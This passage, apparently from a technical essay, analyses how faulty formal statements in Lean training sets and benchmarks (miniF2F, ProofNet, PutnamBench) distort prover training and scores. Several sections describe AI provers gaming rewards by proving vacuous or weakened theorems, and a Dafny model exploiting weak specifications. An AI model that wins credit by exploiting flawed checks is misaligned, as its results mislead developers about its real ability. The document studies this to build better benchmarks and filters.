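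Comparing two differently trained provers on one problem can't show whether training taught the exploit. A better test would give DeepSeek-Prover-V2 pairs of statements, one vacuous and one repaired, and compare its attempts from before and after reinforcement learning. If training taught the exploit, the later model should look for contradictions more often, perhaps even in the repaired statements, where there are none. But it could also do so because it had become better at proving theorems. To rule this out, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same problems, repairing the vacuous statements for only one. DeepSeek could also search its accepted training proofs for ones that never use the goal.

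### Rewards within a group of attempts

The arithmetic of the reward shows how such a habit could form. Many training methods judge an attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same statement. In the method that *Leanabell-Prover-V2* describes, the prover writes a group of proofs, Lean checks them, and the training program gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

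where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. The further the advantage is from 0, the stronger the push.

Suppose one attempt in a group of 8 succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The success gets $(1 - 0.125)/0.331 \approx 2.65$, and each failure gets $(0 - 0.125)/0.331 \approx -0.38$. With $k$ successes out of 8, each success gets $\sqrt{(8-k)/k}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{k/(8-k)}$.

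| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no signal |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | no signal | none |

If all the attempts in a group fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean. Leanabell-Prover-V2's training excludes such groups. A false statement always produces such a group, because no attempt can prove it, and so does a statement so trivial that every attempt succeeds. Both waste computing time without changing the prover.

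Wrong statements cause trouble when the prover solves them some of the time. Suppose a training set contains a vacuous statement like `mathd_algebra_275`, and the prover attempts it eight times. Seven attempts work through the exponents as a student would, and fail. One simplifies the hypothesis, finds a contradiction and succeeds. The program then gives the successful attempt +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, although those seven may contain the correct solution to the problem as stated in words. A lone success gets even more in a larger group, such as $\sqrt{23} \approx 4.80$ in the groups of 24 that Leanabell-Prover-V2 uses.

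The advantage for finding the contradiction shrinks as more attempts find it. Once half of them do, each success gets only +1, and once they all do, the statement provides no training signal. Faithful statements then discourage looking for contradictions, because an attempt that looks for one in consistent hypotheses fails and gets a negative advantage whenever another attempt succeeds. Whether a prover ends up with a lasting tendency to look for contradictions therefore depends on the mix of statements and can't be predicted from the formula alone.

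A weakened statement works in the same way, since any attempt that finds the shortcut earns the reward. If the easier theorem still takes real mathematics to prove, the prover may learn something useful from it.

### Filters by pass rate

Since a prover learns nothing from groups of attempts with no successes or no failures, developers try to leave out statements that produce them. Before training, they let the prover attempt each statement a few times and select statements by pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. For Leanabell-Prover-V2, the developers used a public autoformalization model to translate problems from NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems in natural language. They made 8 attempts at each statement and kept those with a pass rate from 1/8 to 1/2. This left about 3,800 statements for a prover built on a Kimina model and 1,700 for one built on DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

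ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) instead describes an upper limit, with statements excluded as too easy if their proof rate was above 1/4. Its reward is also 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise, apart from a formatting penalty, but its training algorithm, VAPO, compares each reward with a second model's prediction instead of a group average, so the figures in the table above do not apply. A false statement still teaches the prover little, because once the prediction has settled at 0, another reward of 0 matches it.

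Other developers select problems in similar ways. *EvolProver* (2025) reports training on 2,718 problems, chosen by how often an earlier version of the model solved them on a single attempt. *Spark-Prover-X1* (2025) reports dropping incorrect or simple theorems before supervised training, in which a model imitates existing proofs.

These pass-rate rules have different effects on wrong statements:

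| Statement | Pass rate | Rule of 1/8 to 1/2 | Upper limit of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0 | drops it | keeps it |
| Vacuous or weakened, with an obvious shortcut | near 1 | drops it | drops it |
| Vacuous or weakened, with a shortcut the prover sometimes finds | for example 1/4 | keeps it | keeps it |
| Faithful but far too hard | 0 | drops it | keeps it |

Keeping only statements that the prover proves in 1/8 to 1/2 of its attempts removes every false statement, as long as Lean works correctly. It also removes the crudest vacuous ones. But it keeps statements whose flaw the prover finds some of the time, and training on these rewards the prover for exploiting the flaw. The selection is also noisy because it uses only 8 attempts. If a shortcut works on 5% of attempts, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the 8 will succeed and the statement will enter the training set. In a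 training group of 24 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 71%.

A filter of this kind can even raise the share of wrong statements. In an invented example, 1,000 translations of very hard problems include 800 faithful ones and 200 wrong ones. The prover sometimes solves 40 of the faithful statements and never solves the other 760. Of the 200 wrong ones, 80 are false, 60 are trivial, and 60 have a flaw that the prover sometimes finds. The filter keeps 40 faithful statements and 60 wrong ones, so the share of wrong statements rises from 20% to 60%. If the original problems were easier and the prover could sometimes solve 400 of the faithful statements, the share would fall to 13%. The danger is greatest when the problems are hard for the prover, because the statements it can solve are then often ones that were accidentally weakened.

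A low pass rate is equally ambiguous. Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026), in *Ax-Prover*, describe NuminaMath-LEAN, a set of about 104,000 formalized competition problems from the group that developed Kimina-Prover. A model wrote 80.7% of the statements and people wrote the rest. Kimina-Prover proved 25% of all the statements during its reinforcement learning and people proved another 11%, leaving 64% unproved. The paper treats these three groups as a rough scale of difficulty, with the unproved statements as the hardest. Its own prover, Ax-Prover, solved 26 of 100 unproved statements, which suggests that many in that group are provable. Ax-Prover also reported some ill-posed theorems, which the paper attributes to autoformalization errors. A false translation of an easy problem can't be proved, so this scale counts it as hard. The scale may also count a hard problem as easy if its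 translation is vacuous.

### Screening autoformalized training sets

Filtering by pass rate does not compare the formal statement with the original problem, so developers who want faithful training data need other checks. The developers of AlphaProof and Aristotle screen for different things.

For AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues trained a version of the language model Gemini to translate problems into Lean, starting from about 2,500 that experts had formalized by hand. They tested it on 50 IMO problems and 50 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. For each problem, they took a vote among several translations, checked the syntax, and briefly tried to prove or disprove the result. Lean experts accepted 60% of the final IMO translations and 64% of the Putnam ones. Acceptance varied by subject, from 81.3% for IMO algebra to 33.3% for combinatorics.

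Those rates may not hold for the 80 million training statements. Many of the source problems were probably easier to translate than olympiad problems, which would raise the accuracy. But the training set contains around 80 translations per problem instead of one carefully selected one, which could lower it. Hubert and colleagues produced many translations of each problem so that at least one would probably be correct. They expected reinforcement learning to deal with the wrong ones, and report that it often resolved them quickly.

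A program called the matchmaker picks each statement and randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. It prioritizes new statements and those that AlphaProof has solved on some recent attempts but not others. It never retries a disproved statement, and it lowers the priority of any statement that AlphaProof keeps proving or keeps failing to settle. A false translation can therefore leave the pool after one disproof. A vacuous translation is true, so it can't be disproved. It stays in the pool until AlphaProof can prove it reliably, and it gets priority while the results are mixed.

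Unlike Leanabell-Prover-V2, AlphaProof discards failed attempts and trains its network on the tactics from successful proofs and disproofs. It is therefore not penalized for failing to find a contradiction, but it still learns to imitate proofs that succeed by finding one.

Harmonic, the company behind the prover Aristotle, screens proofs as well as statements. According to *Aristotle* (2025), its system translates a problem, judges the translation using feedback from Lean, and corrects it. A filter then removes trivial proofs from the data that teaches the model which tactics to try. If the dataset includes an informal proof, a judge predicts whether the formal proof is faithful to it, and the developers discard formal proofs that do not match. This check would probably catch a case like `mathd_algebra_275`, because the informal proof manipulates exponents and the formal one derives a contradiction.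 It may also discard a faithful statement that the prover has solved by a new method.

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) acknowledges that its language-model filter may misjudge and discard some valid statements, but accepts this as a minor drawback of producing data faster. Such filters can also let wrong statements into the training set. In a case from *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a judge accepted a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals as faithful although its hypotheses contradicted each other. A test for contradictions can catch some of these cases. Breen and colleagues note that Lean Workbook, a set of 57,000 model-written statements, had a reported accuracy of 93.5% after filtering, but later analyses found errors of meaning in a nontrivial fraction of it.

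A translation error that gets through can reappear in a whole family of training problems. When Goedel-Prover-V2 fails on a hard problem, the developers extract intermediate goals from the attempt and add them, with their preconditions, to the training data as new statements. If the original hypotheses contradict each other, every extracted goal that keeps them is vacuous too. Aristotle's training also turns proofs of intermediate goals into separate examples, which carries the same risk.

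### Practice on the wrong theorem

Hubert and colleagues count every translation as useful practice, faithful or not, which directly addresses these worries. A misformalized statement is still a definite claim in Lean. If the kernel accepts a proof of it, every step is valid, and a prover that learns from those steps learns real mathematics, even if the statement is not the one intended.

This argument is strong when the goal is to train a prover in general. A theorem about primes between 2 and 10 may be a poor translation, but proving it still takes correct use of Lean's tactics and library. Even spotting contradictions is useful, because many proofs split into cases and have to rule out the impossible ones. Learning to disprove false statements helped AlphaProof at the 2024 IMO. Several problems asked contestants to find an answer, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers and AlphaProof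 tried to refute the wrong ones. Within ten minutes of search per candidate, it disproved 99% of them for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

AlphaProof's overall results also support the argument. While it trained mostly on machine translations, its scores rose steadily on three benchmarks of statements that people had formalized. It went on to prove three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, again from statements written by experts. The many unfaithful statements in its training data did not prevent it from becoming a strong prover. But Hubert and colleagues do not report a second AlphaProof trained only on faithful statements, so the results cannot show whether the errors helped its performance, hurt it or made no difference.

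The argument is much weaker for vacuous statements. They are valid theorems, but a prover can solve them all with the same kind of move, whether the original problem was about a triangle or a prime number. A thousand of them, each from a different problem, therefore offer far less variety than one would expect. False statements offer practice only where training rewards disproofs.

A proof of the wrong theorem doesn't show that the prover solved the problem it was given, however much the prover learned from it. If a developer reports that a prover solved a third of a set of olympiad problems in training, that count shouldn't include such proofs. They can also mislead a developer who uses the results to decide which subjects need more practice. If most combinatorics translations are wrong, a rising score in combinatorics may be weak evidence that the prover is getting better at combinatorics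 problems.

Some provers are also given the original problem in words. Leanabell-Prover-V2's prompt contains both the problem in words and its Lean translation, and Seed-Prover's developers randomly add hints or whole proofs in natural language. When the translation is wrong, an attempt that follows the words may fail, while one that ignores them and exploits the Lean statement gets the reward. This could train a prover to ignore the words whenever the two disagree. That may be acceptable for a system whose only task is to prove formal statements, but it is bad training for one that should detect when a statement does not match the problem.

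### Training with and without a filter

The clearest evidence would come from comparing the same prover trained on filtered and on unfiltered statements. Tan's thesis comes close, but its tasks are Dafny programs rather than Lean theorems. In Dafny, the corresponding error is a specification that is too weak or gives the answer away.

Tan first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on tasks derived from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. The average reward on validation tasks, which the model had not trained on, rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then read the model's answers to the five validation tasks that the training program had logged, and found that much of the success came from flawed specifications. One was the weak specification for the cowbell exercise. Another, for an exercise about the remaining area of a farm, included a helper function that already computed the result,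 so the model only had to call it. Five tasks are too few to estimate how common such flaws were, but the model's answers to them had also become short and repetitive, as one would expect if it was relying on shortcuts.

Tan next asked Claude Opus 4.5 to grade specifications from a larger benchmark from 0 to 3 on faithfulness, difficulty, and how much of the solution they leaked. Filtering by these grades kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS. On this set, the reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. Tan interprets the lower scores as a sign that the reward had become harder to earn by exploiting specifications and more closely tied to real ability.

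The drop fits that reading, but it doesn't show that filtering produced a better model. Tan tested each model on tasks from its own collection, so the second model faced a harder test. The filtered run also drew on more sources and used a different output format. Its reward fell on both the training tasks and the held-out ones, which suggests that learning had stalled. Harder tasks can cause this when they leave more groups without a success. In a later run, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 31.1% of the held-out tasks with up to four attempts at each and access to the verifier's error messages. That result doesn't isolate the filter's effect either, because too many other things changed at once.

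A cleaner experiment in Lean would train two copies of one prover on the same problems, one using the raw translations and the other using expert-corrected versions, with the same number of attempts for each copy. It would then test both on the same expert-checked statements. If Hubert and colleagues are right about general practice, the two copies should do about equally well. A second test, on deliberately vacuous statements paired with repaired versions, would show whether the copy trained on raw translations had also learned to look for contradictions, as Zhu suspected of DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

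## Errors found in miniF2F, ProofNet and PutnamBench

A benchmark with a few hundred problems is small enough to check by hand, unlike a training set of 80 million statements. People have checked all or part of three widely used benchmarks and found errors in every one, even though humans, not models, wrote the statements.

### The audit of miniF2F

miniF2F appeared in 2021. Its 488 problems come from textbooks and from competitions such as the IMO and the American AMC contests, and each has an English and a formal statement. Half of them form a test set and the other half a validation set, which developers use while building a prover. The first Lean statements were in Lean 3, and volunteers later converted them to Lean 4.

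In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the benchmark's English and Lean statements by hand. They treated the benchmark as a competition in which an AI system reads a problem in English, translates it into Lean and proves the result. They wanted each theorem to match the original competition problem because a contestant who proves a simplified version of an olympiad problem gets little or no credit. They found mismatches in more than half of the problems and changed over 300 Lean statements.

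Three groups matter most for a prover's score:

| Group | Test set | Validation set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| Simplified | 40 | 48 | 88 |

The unprovable statements had errors such as missing brackets or the wrong Mathlib function. A simplified statement might omit part of the problem, add a helpful assumption, or cover only non-negative real numbers when the problem is about all real numbers. Ospanov and colleagues call a statement "excessively" simplified if the simplification changes the goal significantly, which is a matter of judgment.

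These groups add up to 185 statements, so more than 100 of the changes were of other kinds. In some of those, the Lean statement had not declared a function that the English describes. The error rate for miniF2F is therefore 3% if only unprovable statements count as errors, 20% if the excessively simplified ones also count, and over 60% if every changed statement counts.

Some of the English statements also had errors: they lacked a condition, did not say what kind of number a variable was, or gave the wrong answer. Ospanov and colleagues corrected these and supply a Lean proof of every statement in the new version. The proofs rule out false statements but not ones that are too easy.

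### Prover scores before and after the repairs

The audit tested five provers on the old and new Lean statements. Each prover made 32 attempts at each statement and got credit if any succeeded. The "after" figures are for the version closest to the original benchmark.

| Prover | 45 excessively simplified test problems, before → after | 36 excessively simplified validation problems, before → after | Whole test set, before → after |
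|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 46.7% → 22.2% | 72.2% → 19.4% | 50.0% → 41.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 73.3% → 28.9% | 72.2% → 25.0% | 58.2% → 48.4% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill | 73.3% → 53.3% | 77.8% → 47.2% | 65.2% → 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 82.2% → 60.0% | 80.6% → 47.2% | 73.4% → 68.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 93.3% → 80.0% | 86.1% → 52.8% | 82.0% → 74.2% |

Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 31 of the 36 excessively simplified validation problems as originally stated, but only 19 after they were corrected. For a third of these problems, it had earned credit for proving an easier theorem and could not prove the real one in 32 attempts. The drop was smaller on the test set, from 42 proofs out of 45 to 36.

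The simplified statements also made differences between provers harder to see. Goedel-Prover-SFT and Kimina-Prover-Distill each proved 33 of the 45 simplified test problems. After the repairs, Goedel-Prover-SFT proved 13 and Kimina-Prover-Distill proved 24. The five provers ranked the same on the whole test set before and after the repairs, but the gap between Goedel-Prover-SFT and Kimina-Prover-Distill grew from 7.0 to 10.6 percentage points.

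It would be easy to put the whole drop in Goedel-Prover-V2's test score down to the simplified problems. The counts do not support this. Its score fell from 200 proofs to 181 out of 244, a loss of 19:

| Group of test problems | Proofs before | Proofs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 excessively simplified | 42 | 36 | −6 |
| 40 simplified | 37 | 33 | −4 |
| 13 unprovable | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| The other 146 | 121 | 104 | −17 |

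Most of the loss came from problems outside the three groups. Other edits may have made those statements harder to prove, and a prover that makes only 32 attempts will gain or lose a few problems by chance. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The pattern also doesn't hold for every prover, since the three groups account for nearly all of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's loss on the test set and all of Goedel-Prover-V2's loss on the validation set.

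The figures also provide a real example of the cancellation that Ammanamanchi and colleagues warned about. Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved ten more test problems because of simplified statements and eight fewer because of unprovable ones. If the test set had no other faults, its score would have been wrong by less than one percentage point, even though 98 of the 244 statements were faulty.

### Starting from the English problem

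The audit also tested the whole competition task, from English problem to finished proof. An autoformalization model made up to 128 attempts to translate each problem, a prover made up to 32 attempts to prove the translation, and the auditors compared the resulting theorem with the original competition problem. They did this themselves because a language model had accepted about 97% of one translator's output, while Lean experts accepted about 66% of it.

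The best pair of models was Kimina's autoformalizer with Goedel-Prover-V2. In the table, "v2s" (simplified) and "v2c" (competition-level) are the audit's two corrected versions.

| Test set | Credit for every accepted proof | No credit for excessively simplified theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| v2s | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| v2c | 65.6% | 61.5% |

On the original benchmark, more than a third of the pair's successes were proofs of theorems that the auditors considered much easier than the competition problem. The two columns differ by 69 problems there but by only 11 on v2s. Both runs used the same models, and the pipeline translates the English text without using the benchmark's Lean statement. If the auditors applied the same standard to both versions, most of the difference must come from faults in the original English, such as incomplete problems that even a careful translator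 would turn into incomplete theorems.

The abstract of *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* gives lower figures for the original benchmark than Goedel-Prover-V2's 49.2%. One sentence puts the best pipeline at about 36%, which is close to Kimina-Prover-Distill's 35.2%. Another describes an improvement from 40% to 70%. The 70% matches the 69.7% that Goedel-Prover-V2 scored after the repairs, but the 40% matches the 40.2% that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored with the same translator. The repairs raised Goedel-Prover-V2's own score by about 20 points instead of 30.

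### Several benchmarks with one name

A paper that reports a miniF2F score may have used any of several versions of the benchmark. The original Lean 4 statements are now often called v1. The Kimina-Prover team reported correcting five unprovable theorems, but their copy still contained the vacuous `mathd_algebra_275`. The audit then added the versions v2s and v2c.

For v2s, Ospanov and colleagues corrected mistakes in the English statements and made the Lean statements match them exactly. If the old Lean statement gave away the answer, they added the answer to the English as well. For v2c, they restored the original wording of the IMO and AMC problems, so the prover has to find the answer itself, or pick it from the choices in a multiple-choice problem, before proving it correct.

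AMC problem `amc12b_2021_p3`, the equation with nested fractions, shows how v2s and v2c differ. In v2s, the task is to prove that $x = 3/4$. In v2c, the English statement omits the answer, and the Lean statement includes the contest's answer choices.

Goedel-Prover-V2 scores 82.0% on the v1 test set, 74.2% on v2s and 72.5% on v2c. A new prover that scored 78% on v2s would be better than Goedel-Prover-V2 on that set, but would look worse if compared with its 82.0% on v1. v2c is better for comparisons with human contestants, because they also had to find the answers.

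The Lean version can also matter, because Mathlib changes between releases and a proof that is short in one version may be longer in another. In the audit, Kimina-Prover-Distill ran on Lean 4.17.0, while both DeepSeek provers and Goedel-Prover-SFT ran on 4.9.0.

### ProofNet

ProofNet was designed to test translation rather than proof. Each of its 371 exercises has an English statement and a trusted formal one, called the reference statement.

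Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, started from two published Lean 4 conversions of ProofNet. Both were almost direct copies of the Lean 3 text, including its errors. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 entries, or 31.8% of the benchmark. They corrected the formal statements, left the English unchanged, and released the result as ProofNet#, which compiles on Lean versions from 4.7.0 to 4.16.0-rc2.

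A formal statement counts as correct here only if it is semantically equivalent to the English. The Lean version of Axler's exercise would fail this strict standard because it leaves out finite dimension, although the omission is harmless to a prover. The 31.8% figure therefore does not mean that a third of the exercises were impossible or too easy to prove.

The errors are more serious for a translator. Many tests of autoformalization compare a new translation with the reference and accept it if Lean can derive each statement from the other. Suppose the reference for the theorem about odd primes were `dropped`, the version without the condition that $p$ is greater than 2. A translation that omits the same condition would pass the test, while the correct translation would fail because a false statement can't be derived from a true one.

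Because 118 references are wrong, a translator that got every exercise right could score as low as 68.2%, depending on how many of the wrong references Lean could still match with the correct translation. The errors could also favour a model that had seen ProofNet during training and learned to reproduce its mistakes. Earlier results in which people judged the translations remain valid, because those judges worked from the English.

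### PutnamBench and its first readers

PutnamBench is a collection of problems from the Putnam competition from 1962 onward. Its first release contained 640 problems, all formalized in the proof assistants Lean 4 and Isabelle, and 412 of them also in Coq. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that two doctoral students and five undergraduates wrote the statements by hand over several months. Writing a statement in one language took about 25 minutes. A second person checked each statement at least once, which took about 10 minutes on average.

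The team published no Lean proofs with the benchmark, to keep them out of future models' training data. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that nobody had tested most of the statements by proving them.

Outside readers found mistakes in PutnamBench almost at once. Tsoukalas (2024) announced the benchmark on the evening of July 17, 2024, in a thread titled *PutnamBench* on the Lean community's forum, and asked for help with errors. David Renshaw found one 23 minutes later in `putnam_2008_b5`, which the team had chosen as an example for its paper. Ten minutes after that, Adam Topaz found the same mistake in `putnam_1988_a2`.

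The mistake was to use an optional parameter as if it were a definition. In Lean, `:=` after a parameter's type gives the parameter a default value. The theorem about odd primes would look like this with the same error:

```lean
theorem default_value (big : ℕ → Prop := fun p => 2 < p)
    (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : big p) : Odd p := by
  sorry
```

The theorem makes a claim about every possible property `big`, including one that holds for all numbers. With that choice and $p = 2$, the claim is false. A reader could easily miss this by taking the first line to mean that `big p` stands for `2 < p`, but the default only saves typing when someone applies the theorem later.

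The Putnam problem asks for all continuously differentiable functions $f$ that take each rational number to a rational number with the same denominator. The version now in the paper uses a hypothesis to fix the meaning of the helper property `fqsat`:

```lean
theorem putnam_2008_b5
    (fqsat : (ℝ → ℝ) → ℚ → Prop)
    (hfqsat : ∀ f q, fqsat f q ↔
      ContDiff ℝ 1 f ∧ (∃ p : ℚ, p = f q ∧ p.den = q.den)) :
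    ∀ f : (ℝ → ℝ), (∀ q : ℚ, fqsat f q) ↔ f ∈ solution
```

Without `hfqsat`, `fqsat` could be a property that is never true. The left side of the equivalence would then be false for every $f$, but $f(x) = x$ is in `solution`, so the theorem would be false.

Other statements contained variables that Lean had added through its auto-implicit feature. Eric Wieser counted "a handful" and began a repair in August 2024.

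### A repair that needed another repair

Problem A5 from 2013, a geometry problem, shows how hard a statement can be to fix. Contestants must prove that if a weighted sum of triangle areas is nonnegative for every choice of points in the plane, then the same sum is nonnegative for every choice of points in three-dimensional space.

Mathlib had no ready-made definition of a triangle's area, so PutnamBench used the volume of the region spanned by the triangle's corners. This works in the plane, where volume means area. Wieser noticed that it makes every area zero in the three-dimensional case, because a flat triangle has no volume. The theorem's conclusion then reduces to $0 \geq 0$, which a prover can establish without the hypothesis.

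Wieser pointed to a two-dimensional measure in Mathlib that also works for surfaces in space. But Joseph Myers found that it does not give ordinary area here, because the statement used `Fin 3 → ℝ` for three-dimensional space, which has the same non-Euclidean distance as `ℝ × ℝ`. In March 2025, eight months after the release, Myers wrote that the statement still had this error.

With `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3)`, the measure would equal the area times a fixed positive constant. That would be enough here, because scaling every area by that constant can't change the sign of a sum. Myers concluded that it is hard to be confident in a formal problem statement without also formalizing a solution.

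### Problems that ask for an answer

About 60% of Putnam problems require contestants to find an answer, such as a number or a set of functions, and prove it correct. miniF2F includes the answer in the theorem statement, which can remove most of the difficulty. PutnamBench puts the answer in a separate definition called `solution`, which a developer can either give to the prover with the correct answer or leave blank for the prover to fill in.

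Leaving the definition of `solution` blank creates a loophole. On the day of the release, Topaz pointed out that when a problem asks whether a claim is true, a prover could define `solution` as the claim itself. The theorem then becomes "the claim is true if and only if the claim is true". He illustrated this with a one-line Lean proof that the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem, is equivalent to its own "solution". Requiring a Boolean answer doesn't help, because Lean can convert the claim to a Boolean.

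Mario Carneiro replied that the answer has to be literally `True` or `False` when someone inspects the file from outside. A program can check this for yes-or-no questions, but Tsoukalas acknowledged that other problems have no general rule for what counts as an acceptable closed form. The team avoided this problem in its own tests by inserting the correct answers.

Some suspected errors are harmless. The one problem that GPT-4 solved in Lean in 2024 was Putnam 1988 B1, which is about composite numbers. Its formal statement writes the composite number as `a * b`, and in May 2025 Ralph Furman suggested that this made the problem slightly easier. He tested several language models on a version closer to the original and found that they did about as well on it. The contest problem also defines a composite number as a product $ab$, so the formal statement is faithful.

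### Continuing repairs

By March 2025 PutnamBench had 657 problems in Lean, including those from the 2024 contest, and Tsoukalas thanked eight outside contributors for new problems and corrections. The project's GitHub issues and pull requests document the repairs. UT Austin's *PutnamBench* website lists 672 Lean problems and still includes a request for readers to report statements that need changes.

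Correcting a benchmark makes older scores harder to compare with new ones. Wieser argued for making corrections anyway, because updating Lean and Mathlib can also change how hard a problem is, and a benchmark frozen on an old release would favour provers that are less useful to people working with the current release. He added that misformalized problems are a poor basis for comparing AI with people, because human contestants almost always get the correct problem, which is usually harder.

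PutnamBench has no error count like the ones for miniF2F and ProofNet. Tsoukalas hoped to have a language model search the whole collection for mistakes, but as of March 2025 he had not had time. Most of the known errors were found because a reader happened to notice them or because they interfered with a prover's work. *Aleph prover* (Logical Intelligence, 2026) reports that the company's prover had led to corrections in 27 problems by January 2026. Those problems make up 4% of the benchmark, and their errors were found after volunteers had been making repairs for a year and a half. As with *Formal Conjectures*, subtler errors have probably gone unnoticed.

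### Two false statements in a nearly solved benchmark

Scores on PutnamBench have risen very quickly:

| Date | System | Problems proved in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4 | 1 of 640 |
| March 2025 | Self-Play Theorem Prover | 8 of 657 |
| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 |
| October 2026 | MAESTRO with Claude Opus 5 | 669 of 672 |

*MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language-model agent directs several others as they work on a proof. The system can also return a disproof, which Lean checks. On PutnamBench, it proved 669 statements and disproved two of the remaining three.

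One of the two is Problem B3 from 2017. It concerns a power series $f(x) = \sum c_n x^n$ in which every coefficient is 0 or 1. Given that $f(2/3) = 3/2$, contestants have to prove that $f(1/2)$ is irrational. This was the Lean version:

```lean
theorem putnam_2017_b3
    (f : ℝ → ℝ) (c : ℕ → ℝ)
    (hc : ∀ n, c n = 0 ∨ c n = 1)
    (hf : ∀ x, f x = ∑' n : ℕ, (c n) * x^n) :
    f (2/3) = 3/2 → Irrational (f 1/2)
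```

The error is in the `f 1/2` at the end. Lean applies a function before it divides, so this means $f(1)/2$, and the theorem is about half the sum of the coefficients instead of the value of the series at one half.

That number is always rational under the theorem's hypotheses. If only finitely many coefficients were 1, $f(2/3)$ would be a finite sum of powers of $2/3$. Such a sum is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 3, so it can't equal $3/2$. Infinitely many coefficients must therefore be 1, so the sum at $x = 1$ diverges. Mathlib defines a divergent sum as 0, so `f 1/2` is 0.

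Some series satisfy $f(2/3) = 3/2$, so the theorem is not vacuous. The powers of $2/3$ add up to 3, and each one is smaller than the sum of all the later ones, so any total from 0 to 3 can be reached by choosing which powers to include. The conclusion is false whenever the hypotheses hold, so the theorem has no proof.

The repair is a pair of brackets:

```lean
f (2/3) = 3/2 → Irrational (f (1/2))
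```

In the repaired theorem, the coefficients are the binary digits of $f(1/2)$. If that number were rational, the digits would eventually repeat. Summing the repeating part at $x = 2/3$ would give a fraction with an odd denominator, which cannot be $3/2$. Even a prover that could find this argument could not use it on the earlier version.

The other false statement comes from Problem B1 of 1974. Contestants have to show that five points on a circle of radius 1 have the largest possible sum of distances exactly when they form a regular pentagon. The Lean version describes a regular pentagon as five points that one can visit in a closed tour with equal steps of positive length, but it doesn't require the points to be distinct.

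An equilateral triangle with two of its corners used twice also fits this description. If the corners are $A$, $B$ and $C$, each step of the tour $A, B, A, B, C, A$ follows a side of the triangle. The ten distances between these five points add up to $8\sqrt{3} \approx 13.86$, while a regular pentagon gives about 15.39. The theorem implies that both arrangements reach the maximum, so it is false.

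As Li and colleagues suggest, requiring the points to be distinct fixes the statement. Each step moves through the same angle around the circle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Reversing direction would return the tour to the point it had just left, so a tour of five distinct points must keep going the same way, which produces a regular pentagon.

### What wrong items do to the top scores

Two errors in 672 problems are 0.3% of the benchmark and would have made no visible difference in 2024. But they are two of the three problems that MAESTRO failed to prove. As provers improve, they solve more of the correct problems but still can't solve the impossible ones, so errors make up a growing share of the unsolved problems.

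A simple formula shows how the effect changes. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ statements, of which $a$ are false and $b$ are too easy. A prover solves a share $p$ of the faithful statements and a larger share $q$ of the easy ones. If the wrong statements would be as hard as the others after repair, the prover's score on the repaired benchmark would be $p$. Its score on the flawed one differs from this by

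$$\frac{b(q-p) - ap}{N}.$$

The miniF2F test set has $N = 244$ statements, of which $a = 13$ are false and $b = 45$ are too easy. If a prover solves half of the faithful statements and 90% of the easy ones, the errors raise its score by 4.7 percentage points. If it solves 99% of the faithful statements and all of the easy ones, the errors lower its score by 5.1 points. A prover that can solve nearly every faithful statement gains little from the easy ones but still fails the false ones.

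The leading systems on PutnamBench now differ by about as many problems as there are known errors in the benchmark. With Claude Opus 5, an ordinary coding agent proved 667 problems and MAESTRO proved 669. Each count comes from one run, so a gap of two problems is weak evidence that MAESTRO is better on this benchmark. Its advantage is clearer with the older Claude Opus 4.8, with which the ordinary agent proved 587 problems and MAESTRO proved 663.

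Rankings can also depend on the benchmark version. Logical Intelligence states that Aleph had solved all 672 problems by August 25, 2026, and that it led the public leaderboard on that date. This score is not directly comparable with MAESTRO's 669. Lean cannot both prove and disprove the same statement if its logic is consistent and the checks worked, so Aleph and MAESTRO must have worked on different versions of at least two problems. On MAESTRO's version, no system could have scored more than 670.

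Lean-IMO-Bench is a set of 60 olympiad problems. With three of the four models that Li and colleagues tested, MAESTRO proved 59 of the statements and disproved the other, a geometry problem whose formal statement did not exclude a special position of one point. A leaderboard that counts only proofs would give MAESTRO 98.3%, even though it settled all 60 statements correctly.

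## Mechanical tests for contradictory, false and trivial statements

Readers found most of PutnamBench's known errors by chance or while trying to prove the problems. Programs can search for some errors more systematically. A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is a poor test of a prover whatever the original problem was, so a program can look for the contradiction without using the original problem. The same is true of a false statement and, less certainly, of a trivial one.

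### Deriving a contradiction

To test for vacuity, a developer keeps the hypotheses, replaces the conclusion with `False` and gives the result to a prover. For the `vacuous` version of the theorem about odd primes, a successful test looks like this:

```lean
example (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h2 : p < 2) : False := by
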